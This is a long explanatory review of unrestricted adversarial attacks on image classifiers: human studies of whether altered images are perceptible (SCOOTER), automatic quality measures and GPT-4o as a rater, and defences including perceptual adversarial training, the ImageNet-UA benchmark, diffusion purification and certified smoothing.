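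People answered different questions in these earlier tests. Song and colleagues asked workers to label pictures and spot fakes, while Bhattad and colleagues asked theirs to choose the more realistic of two pictures. Fazlija and colleagues argue that no earlier study gives statistically significant evidence about imperceptibility. They say most lack basics such as a calculation of how many raters are needed or a check that raters are paying attention. This is a little harsh, because their review leaves out the warp test by Xiao and colleagues, which was large enough to detect a very slight advantage over guessing.

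### The photographs and the raters

SCOOTER's victim model is an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench for an l∞ budget of 4/255. The researchers picked it so that an attack could not succeed with faint noise. They started from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set and kept the 39,394 that show exactly one ImageNet object. For each class, they took up to five photographs that the model classified correctly with the highest confidence. They then removed photographs with watermarks, filters or coloured frames by hand, because raters might have marked a watermarked original as modified. This left 2,966 photographs.

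They recruited raters through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and accepted only people who reported fluent English and normal colour vision. The raters then had to pass three checks:

- They had to answer all five items of a colour-vision test correctly.
- They had to find the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had made these edits by hand with photo filters, so the pairs did not train raters to spot a particular attack.
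- Six of the images in the main task were attention checks. Three were badly corrupted photographs, and three carried a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Failing two of the six disqualified a rater.

Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 remained. The colour test removed 17, the edited pairs 16 and the attention checks 5, and another 16 dropped out or had technical trouble. Many people failed the colour test because they never chose "I don't see a digit", so some were probably careless rather than colour-blind.

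Each remaining rater saw 50 untouched photographs and 50 images altered by a single attack, one at a time and in random order. They rated each image from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), with 0 for "unsure". There were 346 raters: 74 for the hue shift, 61 each for cAdv and Natural Color Fool, and 50 each for DiffAttack, ACA and the probabilistic method of Zhang and colleagues (2024), which SCOOTER lists as AdvPP. They gave 17,300 ratings to real photographs and 17,300 to altered images.

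In 2024 Fazlija and colleagues originally planned to recruit 690 people per attack and have them move a slider between −100 and +100. After the first three experiments, they simulated smaller studies by drawing 50 of the actual raters at random, 50 million times for each attack. The averages hardly changed from draw to draw, so they settled on 50 raters.

The researchers also used the simulations to set the margin within which real and altered images count as equally realistic. The average rating for real photographs never moved more than about 0.19 points from its full-sample value, so they set the margin at 0.2. The margin therefore reflects how much an average can vary with the choice of raters, not how large a difference has to be to matter in practice.

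### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that two averages are the same and rejects it only if there is enough evidence against it. An attacker could therefore show the images to five people, find no significant difference because the sample was so small, and call the attack imperceptible. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than the margin, so the attacker needs evidence to reject it.

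Let Δ be the average rating of real photographs minus the average rating of altered ones. To count as imperceptible, an attack has to reject both of these hypotheses, each with a p-value below 0.05:

Δ < −0.2 (the altered images look more real, by more than the margin)
Δ > 0.2 (the real photographs look more real, by more than the margin)

The second hypothesis is the one that matters here. Its test uses the observed gap Δ̂ and its standard error SE, which measures how much the gap would vary between repeated studies:

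t = (Δ̂ − 0.2) / SE

The p-value is the probability of a t this low or lower if the true gap were exactly 0.2. Suppose the standard error is 0.1. An observed gap of 0 gives t = −2 and a p-value of about 0.02, so the attacker can reject the hypothesis. A gap of 0.25 gives t = 0.5 and a p-value of about 0.69, which is inconclusive because the true gap could easily lie on either side of the margin. A gap of 1.1 gives t = 9 and a p-value very close to 1, because almost every study would find a smaller gap than that if the true gap were 0.2.

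A p-value near 1 is therefore strong evidence that the gap exceeds the margin, because the test in the other direction has a p-value of one minus this one. All six attacks had an upper-bound p-value of 1.000, so the p-value in the other direction is almost zero. Fazlija and colleagues write as if the failure to reach significance were itself evidence of a large gap, but a p-value of 0.69 would also fail to reach significance and would not be evidence of one. Their conclusion is still correct because the p-values were near 1.

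They estimated the gaps with a mixed-effects model, which accounts for some raters being harsher than others and some photographs looking stranger than others. Simple averages could mislead because each rater saw only a random sample of the images.

### All the attacks were visible

The table gives the results, with the gaps calculated before rounding. The last row is from a seventh experiment in the paper's revised version, with 50 new raters. It tested an unrestricted attack by Liu and colleagues, who won the 2021 contest. The attack changes an image's style and adapts its strength to each photograph.

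| Attack | Success (%) | Altered images | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| Adaptive style attack | 3.6 | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

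Natural Color Fool fooled the model on 92% of the photographs, but people rated its images closest to "definitely modified". AdvPP had the best rating of the six main attacks but fooled the model only 8% of the time. Its images still scored 1.1 points below real photographs, more than five times the margin. The style attack got a similar rating but fooled the model on just 108 photographs. Its upper-bound p-value was 0.99985, so it also clearly failed the test.

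The researchers had guessed that more sophisticated attacks would look more convincing. The diffusion attacks mostly beat the colour attacks, but the 2018 hue shift, the simplest attack, scored higher than DiffAttack and about level with ACA. The hue shift's successful images tended to have a subtle greyish tint, while Natural Color Fool often put strong colours over the whole picture and cAdv left distinct patches. DiffAttack made some textures unnaturally smooth and often damaged writing. AdvPP sharpened edges and bent objects in the background.

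Raters also judged real photographs differently depending on which altered images were mixed with them. Real photographs averaged about 0.9 to 1.0 in the first four experiments, but 0.59 when mixed with AdvPP's images and 0.49 with the style attack's. Raters for AdvPP and ACA spent over 8 seconds on each image, compared with 6 to 7 for the others. Subtle changes seem to have made people suspicious of the real photographs too. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore a fairer way to compare attacks than the altered images' ratings alone, and it puts ACA slightly ahead of the hue shift.

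However, the attacks were rated on different sets of photographs. Raters saw only successful images, so AdvPP's score comes from the 241 photographs on which it worked, and Natural Color Fool's from a pool of more than 2,700. AdvPP may look subtle partly because it succeeded only where a small change was enough. If it had kept changing the other photographs until the model failed, its average rating would probably have been lower.

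Among images from the same attack, how real an image looked was almost unrelated to how many models it fooled. The researchers tested the rated images on four other networks and calculated the rank correlation between the number of networks each image fooled and its human rating. Rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The correlation ranged from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv.

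### Automatic scores and GPT-4o

Researchers wouldn't need human raters if an automatic measure agreed with them. Fazlija and colleagues tested several kinds of automatic measure. Some compare whole sets of images, as FID does. The table shows two of these, both computed from DINOv2 features, where lower values mean a closer match to the real photographs. It also shows average ratings from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can judge images. The attacks are ordered by human rating, and the image counts follow from the success rates.

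| Attack | Images | People | GPT-4o | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 241 | −0.52 | 0.50 | 1,865 | 0.049 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 422 | −1.06 | −0.91 | 1,329 | 0.041 |
| ACA | 1,270 | −1.16 | −0.63 | 793 | 0.235 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | −1.39 | −1.51 | 696 | 0.408 |
| cAdv | 914 | −1.67 | −1.41 | 548 | 0.074 |
| Natural Color Fool | 2,735 | −1.69 | −1.50 | 147 | 0.067 |

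The Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID, ranks the six attacks in exactly the reverse of the human order. When the researchers combined the rankings from eight automatic measures, Natural Color Fool came first by a wide margin, and AdvPP and ACA came last. They describe this as almost the opposite of the human ranking and conclude that such measures cannot be relied on alone.

The reversal is probably exaggerated, though. A Fréchet distance tends to be larger when one of the sets is small, because a few hundred images give a poor estimate of how thousands of features vary together. AdvPP had the fewest images and the largest distance, and Natural Color Fool had the most images and the smallest distance. The small sets also cover fewer kinds of object than the full collection of real photographs, which adds to the distance even if every picture looks perfect. The kernel distance is designed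 to avoid the error from small samples, and it ranks the hue shift and AdvPP as the top two, as people did, but its ranking of the other four still matches people's poorly. Papers that compute FID from the same number of images for every attack avoid the distortion caused by unequal set sizes, so SCOOTER's result is weaker evidence against their scores than it first appears.

Other measures compare each altered image with its original. The researchers tested 15 of these, including LPIPS, and none worked for all six attacks. The best was TOPIQ, a neural network that predicts perceived quality. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for the hue shift and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

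Some of this disagreement must come from the ratings themselves. Natural Color Fool had so many images that each received fewer than two ratings on average, and even a perfect measure could not predict one person's opinion of a picture very well. Almost all of its images also scored near the bottom, so there were few differences to rank. But AdvPP's images received about ten ratings each, and TOPIQ still reached only 0.10 on them, so noise cannot be the whole explanation.

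GPT-4o did better as a rater. The researchers gave it much the same instructions as the human raters and showed it one image at a time. It gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs and negative ratings to between 88.7% and 94.7% of the images from DiffAttack and the three colour attacks. It caught only 61.4% of ACA's images and 29.5% of AdvPP's, and on balance it rated AdvPP's images as probably real. A researcher relying on GPT-4o alone might have judged AdvPP a success.

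GPT-4o compares better with human raters if its ratings are also read as gaps. Its average rating for real photographs was 1.81, far above the human average of 0.87, so its gap for AdvPP was 1.31 points, slightly more than the human gap. Ranking the attacks by gap gives the same order for GPT-4o and people, except that DiffAttack is last for GPT-4o and fourth for people. GPT-4o also cost at most about $5 per attack, compared with about $293 for human raters. Newer models have since replaced it, and anyone could use SCOOTER's published images and ratings to test whether they do better.

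### Looking altered and losing meaning

Raters judged whether an image looked modified but were not asked what it showed. They were instructed to count greyscale, filters, unusual colours and sharpened edges as modifications. SCOOTER therefore tests whether changes are imperceptible but not whether they preserve meaning, although its own definition requires both. The low scores are not evidence against an attack meant only to preserve meaning, such as the hue shift.

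Results on other networks give a hint about whether the changed images still show the original object. An ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 65.6% of Natural Color Fool's images correctly, and a vision transformer 91.6%. If networks that the attack was not built against can recognise most of the objects, people probably can too. This is less clear for ACA's images. Fazlija and colleagues describe them as new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with an abstract version of the main object. Of the ACA images that people rated, more than half fooled all four of the other networks, compared with 17% for DiffAttack and at most about 5% for the remaining attacks. ACA may transfer unusually well, or many of its pictures may no longer show the object, and only human labels could settle which explanation is right.

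The choice of victim model also affects how the attacks look. The researchers attacked an adversarially trained model using settings that the original papers had validated on ordinary ResNet-50 networks. An attack that changes an image until the model fails may have to change it much more when the model is adversarially trained, especially if the model classifies the original photograph with high confidence. This may explain why cAdv did so much worse here than in the test by Bhattad and colleagues, whose workers often preferred its images to the originals. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that the changes were stronger in their dataset than in the original papers' example pictures. They suggest that either the victim's robustness or the use of flattering examples in those papers was the cause. New settings might have improved the images' appearance, the attacks' success rates or both. Testing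 all six attacks on a second model would have cost about $1,750 for raters, plus computing time.

Raters also knew what to look for. The study's title on Prolific was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", half of the images in the main task were altered, and accurate raters could earn a place on a leaderboard. The checks had already removed people who were poor at spotting edits, but this filter probably mattered little. Including seven people who had found only four of the six edited pictures barely changed the result for cAdv, from −1.67 to −1.65. Telling raters to expect altered images may have mattered more. It cannot help them tell real and altered images apart if the two look the same, but it makes them search for flaws they would otherwise pass over. SCOOTER's conditions resemble those of an inspector checking images for tampering, who would notice more than someone scrolling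 past a photograph.

The sample has other peculiarities, but they seem unlikely to change the conclusion. The median rater was 29, South Africans were the largest national group, and people used their own screens. In each experiment, altered images had an average rating well below that of real ones in every age group and for both sexes. After the first experiment, the researchers changed the instructions and removed some difficult practice pairs, so small differences between the hue shift and the later attacks mean little.

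### Other studies since 2025

Fazlija and colleagues first released SCOOTER in July 2025, marked as under review. As of October 2026, no outside group is known to have repeated it or published a reply. The same team ran the seventh experiment, using the same protocol.

The closest thing to an independent check is a small test in *Latent Transfer Attack*, in which eight people judged whether single images were original or modified. They called DiffAttack's images original 57.0% of the time, compared with 91.5% for unaltered photographs. The paper gives 50% as the chance level, but the rate for unaltered photographs is the better comparison. DiffAttack's changes were visible here too, though apparently less so than in SCOOTER, perhaps because fooling an adversarially trained network takes larger changes. The paper treats the test as only a rough indication.

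The same eight people called images from two bounded attacks original only 11.5% and 19.2% of the time, so a pixel budget doesn't guarantee that people will miss the noise. But results vary widely between bounded attacks. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests noise made to fool vision-language models. Viewers who knew that some images were altered flagged 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, and 27.4% at a budget of 8. Their accuracy on clean images also fell at the smaller budget, which suggests they were guessing more.

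People may be noticing marks left by the attack rather than the use of a generative model. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted pictures into real photographs and images from the generator Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time, although they spent about 7 seconds on each image, about as long as SCOOTER's raters did. Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, so the figure doesn't apply to all generated images, but it shows that a generator can produce pictures that people struggle to tell from real photographs. None of SCOOTER's three diffusion attacks was nearly as hard to detect.

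Two other studies asked people what the images showed. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concerns images that a car's vision system identifies as a certain traffic sign but people do not. Its 121 participants judged whether each image contained a real sign of that type and, separately, how inconspicuous it looked. For an earlier attack whose images included the word "STOP", 68% of participants saw a stop sign. The model's answer matched the majority's, so these images were not adversarial examples. A rating of how realistic they looked would not have revealed this.

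Some labels also require expert judges. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes an attack that makes a model diagnose the wrong disease. Clinicians checked the altered X-rays and found that they frequently still supported the original diagnosis. A crowd worker might have been able to tell whether such an X-ray looked edited, but not whether it still showed signs of the disease.

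## Defences against attacks outside the pixel budget

Adversarial training prepares a network only for the kind of change that appears in its training images. A network trained to resist faint noise may still misclassify a warped photograph, and a defender rarely knows which change an attacker will choose. A defender can abstain on suspicious images, as Google's contest allowed, but researchers have also looked for defences that still classify them. They have trained networks against a wider set of changes, tested them on attacks not used in training, cleaned images before classifying them, and proved that certain changes cannot alter the classification.

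### Why protection does not carry over

The adversarial training objective does not constrain the network's answers outside the training attack's budget. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured the consequences on CIFAR-10. They trained each network against a single attack, then tested it on l∞ noise of up to 8/255, l2 noise of up to 1, the warp of Xiao and colleagues, and ReColorAdv. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

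| Trained against | Unaltered images | l∞ noise | l2 noise | Warp | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| l∞ noise | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| l2 noise | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |
| Warp | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 |

Training against the warp gave almost no protection against noise, and training against noise gave little against the warp. Training against noise did help against recolouring, as Laidlaw and Feizi had already found.

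Training against larger l∞ noise can make a network less robust to other attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against l∞ noise on ImageNet-100, a subset with a hundred classes, and tested them on six other attacks. They scored each network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that same attack. Raising the training budget from 8 to 32 on the 0–255 scale improved the score against l∞ noise from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowered the average over the other six attacks from 42.2 to 31.8, a decline that an evaluation with l∞ noise alone would not have shown.

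Training against several attacks at once helps more, but it takes a lot of computation and the defender has to know the attacks in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on CIFAR-10 and measured the share of images that a network classified correctly under all four attacks. The share was 0.7% when they picked one attack at random for each training step, 14.7% when they minimised the average loss across attacks, and 21.4% when they minimised the largest loss. The last two methods multiply the training time by the number of attacks.

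### Training within a perceptual limit

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the pixel budget with a limit on LPIPS. Let φ(x) be the list of a network's internal features for an image x, rescaled so that every layer counts fairly. The distance between the original and the altered image x̃ is:

d(x, x̃) = ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖₂

Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with a limit on perceptual distance in place of the pixel budget. The attack may produce any image x̃ whose perceptual distance d(x, x̃) from the original image x is at most ε.

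The features can come from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, or from the network being trained, in which case the distance changes during training. This version of LPIPS leaves out the standard version's weights, which are fitted to human judgements, so its limits are not on the same scale as the LPIPS scores in attack papers.

LPIPS is useful because it gives similar distances to noise, warps and colour changes that people notice at about the same rate, even though their pixel distances are very different. A single LPIPS limit can therefore cover all of them, whereas an lp budget would have to be huge to do so.

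Enforcing the limit is harder than with a pixel budget, because the program cannot simply set each colour value back to the nearest allowed one. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, or LPA, uses a penalty instead:

maximise M(x̃, y) − λ · max( 0, d(x, x̃) − ε )

M is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with the distance beyond it. If the limit ε is 0.5 and the penalty weight λ is 10, an image at a distance of 0.7 has a penalty of 2. LPA searches for a suitable λ and pulls the final image back inside the limit. Training uses a faster version, Fast-LPA, which skips both steps, so its images sometimes exceed the limit. With Fast-LPA, perceptual training is nearly as fast as ordinary adversarial training.

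To check LPIPS distance against human perception, the researchers showed online workers an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and asked whether they were the same. They collected about 14,000 judgements on seven attacks at several strengths. Workers called identical images different only 4.1% of the time. An attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often workers noticed a difference, although SCOOTER later found little agreement on individual images.

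The researchers used these judgements to make the attacks about equally visible, then tested networks on ImageNet-100. Perceptual training used none of the five attacks in the next table. One of them, the JPEG attack, alters the frequency values stored in a compressed image file. "All five" is the share of images that a network classified correctly under every one of the five attacks. LPA is a separate test.

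| Training | Unaltered images (%) | l∞ noise (%) | Warp (%) | Recolouring (%) | All five (%) | LPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| l∞ noise | 81.7 | 55.7 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| l2 noise | 75.3 | 46.1 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| Perceptual, own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 75.7 | 46.8 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

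Models trained with perceptual training were more than twice as accurate under all five attacks as models trained with l2 training. Perceptual training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 13 to 17 points compared with ordinary training, about as much as l2 training did.

The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10. The network that used its own features kept 21.9% accuracy under all four attacks and 82.4% on unaltered images, compared with 21.4% and 84.0% for the network trained to minimise the largest loss. However, perceptual training took a quarter of the time and used none of the four attacks. AlexNet features raised accuracy under attack to 27.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 71.6%.

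LPA breaks these networks almost completely, as the last column shows. On CIFAR-10, it left 2.1% accuracy with the network's own features and 9.8% with AlexNet's. The training therefore protects against several narrower attacks, but not against a thorough search of the LPIPS-limited images it was meant to cover. The limit also excludes some unrestricted attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to defend against changes that people do not notice, so their defence does not cover a bright green dog, even though people still recognise it as a dog.

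### Testing on attacks that the defender has not seen

A defence may also do well on one set of unfamiliar attacks and badly on the next, so the choice of test attacks matters. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues addressed this in a 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), which offers nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. Each attack has its own set of adjustable numbers δ and changes the image through a function A:

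x_adv = A(x, δ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The program finds δ by projected gradient descent, using the victim model's weights. A budget still applies, but to the attack's settings instead of the pixels.

Eight of the nineteen make up the main test, called ImageNet-UA:

- Wood lays a pattern of rings over the picture, and Gabor adds striped noise.
- Snow adds flakes of varying intensity, and Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons.
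- Glitch turns the picture grey, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar.
- Pixel averages the colours within blocks, as in a low-resolution image.
- JPEG alters the frequency values of the compressed image.
- Elastic is a smoothed version of the warp by Xiao and colleagues.

A model's score, UA2, is its average accuracy over the eight test attacks. The defender may tune a method on the other eleven attacks, but may not train on these eight. The researchers chose medium attack strengths for the main score and ran a human study to check that the images kept their meaning.

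| Model | Unaltered images (%) | l∞ noise, 4/255 (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large transformer | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |
| ViT-base, trained against l∞ noise | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against l∞ noise | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, extra training data | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| Swin-base | 85.3 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained against l2 noise | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
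| ResNet-50, trained against l∞ noise | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

DINOv2, which ranked first, was pretrained on a very large collection of images and was not adversarially trained. It also has the second-highest accuracy on unaltered images in the table. But its lead depends on a single attack, Kaleidoscope, under which it kept 46.2% accuracy while the adversarially trained ViT-base kept 8.1%. Without Kaleidoscope, ViT-base would lead by 28.3% to 25.1%. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

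A comparison of two generations of ConvNeXt provides better evidence for pretraining. At 198 million weights, the first generation scored 10.6% and the second 19.1%. The second generation adds pretraining without labels and a new way of rescaling internal values, and it was 1.5 points more accurate on unaltered images. Scale helped less in 2019 experiments by Kang and colleagues, where training a network on roughly a billion images raised its relative score only from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image changes, raised a ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without adversarial examples.

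The two approaches also work together. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined adversarial training with PixMix, which mixes other pictures into the training images. UA2 rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 89.3% to 91.4%. Another network, trained on a large collection of CIFAR-10-style images from a diffusion model, reached 51.2%, with 95.2% on unaltered images. Robustness to unfamiliar attacks can therefore improve without reducing accuracy on unaltered images.

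Perceptual adversarial training did less well here than in its creators' tests. On the hundred-class version of ImageNet-UA, it scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained against lp noise. Adding a penalty for variation in the network's high-level features raised the score to 29.5%. Despite these gains, every model in this test, including DINOv2, misclassified about 70% or more of the attacked images.

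ImageNet-UA also omits many of the attacks that worry defenders most. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded attacks that depend on generative models, which are hard to bound and can be unstable. None of the eight main attacks gives an object a plausible new colour or redraws its texture with a diffusion model, so a model with a high score may still fail against those changes.

RobustBench does not rank models against unrestricted attacks. Its four leaderboards for adversarial attacks all set an lp budget, and its others cover ordinary corruptions such as blur. ImageNet-UA has public code, so anyone can test a newer model, but its published ranking includes no model from after 2023 and so does not show how the large pretrained models of 2026 compare. The ConvNeXt results suggest that some of these models would score higher than their predecessors, but the published scores are low enough that even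 those models could still fail often.

### Cleaning the image first

Purification tries to undo the attack before classification, without changing the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called DiffPure. It adds random noise to the incoming image, stops well before the picture disappears, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. As in the training of Stable Diffusion, the image is weighted by √α and the noise by √(1 − α), where α falls as the stopping point t* rises. The classifier receives only the denoised picture. Because the diffusion model is trained on ordinary photographs, the defender doesn't need to know the attack or retrain the classifier.

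Suppose colour values run from −1 to 1 and α is 0.9. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.316, or about 40 levels on the 0–255 scale. An attack with a budget of 8 levels changes each value by less than 8 levels, so the random noise masks it. When the diffusion model rebuilds the fine detail, it uses patterns typical of photographs and is unlikely to restore the attacker's.

A broad colour change survives this treatment. Averaged over 10,000 pixels, the random noise shrinks from 40 levels to about 0.4, so the overall colour of a wall or coat is still visible. If that colour is common in photographs, the diffusion model will keep it. It may also keep texture that another diffusion model has redrawn, because that texture may look typical enough. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot defend against colour-related changes.

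Adding noise provably always brings the distribution of attacked images closer to that of clean ones, whatever the kind of attack. But erasing a large colour change may require so much noise that the object disappears too. The upper bound on the distance between the purified and the clean image starts at the size of the attacker's change and grows as more noise is added, so it limits the damage from purification but does not guarantee any repair.

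On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure had 88.2% accuracy on unaltered images, 70.0% under l∞ noise, 70.9% under l2 noise and 55.0% under the warp. In the same four tests, the network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with its own perceptual features had 82.4%, 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4%. DiffPure's advantage was about 40 points against l∞ noise but less than 9 against the warp. DiffPure also had to add more noise to get its best result against the warp, which fits the explanation above.

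Raising the stopping point t* lowers accuracy on unaltered images. With a larger CIFAR-10 network, that accuracy fell from 91.03% to 89.02% when t* rose from 0.075 to 0.1. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 behind DiffPure had 67.79% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50 in the ImageNet-UA table. Under l∞ noise of 4/255, accuracy with DiffPure was 40.93%. Purification time also grows in proportion to t*, and Nie and colleagues consider the method too slow for real-time tasks.

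These accuracies under attack depend on how well the attacker can search through the purifier. A white-box attacker needs gradients through every denoising step, which usually takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues solved a second equation backwards to compute the gradients with constant memory, and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. When they replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version, accuracy under l∞ noise fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They attribute the difference to the protection from randomness, but part of it could come from the attack working poorly against a noisy target.

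*DiffAttack* (2023), which is unrelated to the photograph-editing attack of the same name, was designed to overcome this difficulty. It argues that earlier attacks on purifiers failed because of unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness, and it reports successful attacks in several settings. Alotaibi and Ahmed now list backpropagation through a purifier in segments as an established image-attack technique. A purifier's accuracy under older attacks is therefore not a reliable estimate of its robustness.

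Two attacks from 2025, TAIGen and ScoreAdv, challenge purification differently, by making the adversarial change during denoising. Roy and colleagues report that purification worked less well on TAIGen's images than on those from the other attacks they tested. *ScoreAdv* also claims to remain effective against defences, and attributes this to how its adversarial steps interact with the denoising. The changes in the finished image have already survived one diffusion model's denoising, so a purifier built on a similar model may also fail to remove them.

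Both results come from the attacks' creators, who report no human labels. Some of the purifier's apparent failures may therefore be pictures in which the attack had damaged the object beyond recognition, so no defence could recover the original label.

### Proving that a change cannot matter

Every defence so far has rested on tests, and a stronger attack can always overturn a test. A certificate instead proves that no change within a stated range alters the model's answer. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, extended certificates from pixel noise to changes such as rotation, scaling, blur, brightness and contrast. If φ(x, α) is the image x after a change of size α, the aim is to find a set S for which:

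g(φ(x, α)) = g(x) for every α in S

Their classifier g applies many random changes of the relevant kind to the image, runs an ordinary network on each version, and returns the class the network predicts most often.

To see why voting gives a guarantee, take a defender who adds a random brightness shift between −40 and +40 levels, with every shift equally likely. Suppose that the network answers "dog" for 90% of the shifts. An attacker who brightens the image by 10 levels moves the range to between −30 and +50. Seven-eighths of the old range is still there, so "dog" can lose at most 12.5 percentage points and must keep at least 77.5% of the vote. In general, a shift of s levels leaves at least:

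0.9 − s/80

"Dog" therefore keeps its majority for any shift below 32 levels, whatever the network does elsewhere. This ignores values that would fall outside the brightness scale.

The argument works because two brightness shifts add up to a single one. Li and colleagues call changes with this property resolvable, and they include contrast, blur and sideways shifts. Rotation is harder because turning an image by 10° and then by 20° blends neighbouring pixels twice, so the result differs slightly from a single 30° turn. For rotation and scaling, the program samples many values across the range, calculates how much the image could change between them, and uses the voting method to cover those changes.

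On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% accuracy, a guarantee that covers every rotation of up to 30° either way. Engstrom and colleagues had found that an ordinary network kept 44.98% accuracy over the same range, but their grid search tried only 31 angles, and an angle in between might have fooled the network. Guarantees against brightness changes matter too, because Li and colleagues report that random changes within 40% cut one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

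Certification takes extra computation because the classifier has to process many versions of each image. It can also lower accuracy on unaltered images, since the network has to recognise heavily altered versions as well as the original. The size of this loss depends on the kind and range of changes the defender wants to cover.

A correct certificate holds against every attack within its range, but an attacker can use changes outside that range. For example, a certificate for rotations of up to 30° does not cover a rotation of 35° or any recolouring. Li and colleagues can certify some combinations of changes, but their method relies on each change being described by a few numbers. The warp of Xiao and colleagues instead uses a separate displacement for every pixel, and an edit inside a diffusion model can change thousands of latent values at once.

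## Why bounded attacks drew most of the research

Unrestricted attacks on image models are no longer scarce, but few defences cover them, and most of what researchers know about how people see the resulting images comes from one study. Any explanation of why bounded attacks have drawn more research has to account for this unevenness.

### Attacks, evaluation and defence

In 2019, Poursaeed and colleagues wrote that most papers dealt with norm-bounded attacks and defences, though they noted a recent surge of interest in unrestricted attacks. In their 2021 survey, Akhtar and colleagues likewise wrote that the vast majority of attacks add a signal to the pixels, and that an overwhelming majority of those signals are norm-bounded. Their basic formula for an attack includes the bound, so they needed a broader one to cover unrestricted examples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered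 Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) still introduces attacks on computer vision as subtle disturbances that people cannot detect.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues called unrestricted attacks a popular and practical research direction, but thought researchers had not studied it thoroughly. A direction can be popular without being thoroughly studied if new attacks appear quickly and no one compares them under the same conditions.

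The exact proportion of bounded to unrestricted work is unknown. Akhtar and colleagues report over 3,000 papers on adversarial attacks and defences in the roughly three years after their first survey in 2018. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, gives more than 2,300 papers in six years, so the two totals must count different things. Neither total separates bounded from unrestricted work. Searching titles for "unrestricted" wouldn't give the proportion either, because it would miss *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, *Functional Adversarial Attacks* and *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*.

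The claim that researchers neglect unrestricted attacks is now out of date. The eighteen papers on image classifiers in Alotaibi and Ahmed's catalogue all date from 2023 or later, and new diffusion attacks were still appearing in August 2026.

Evaluation of unrestricted attacks has not kept up with their development. In their discussion of image quality, Fazlija and colleagues cite sixteen papers on these attacks. Three did not assess quality, six relied on automatic measures, and only seven asked people to judge it. The list is not complete, but it includes most of the best-known attacks.

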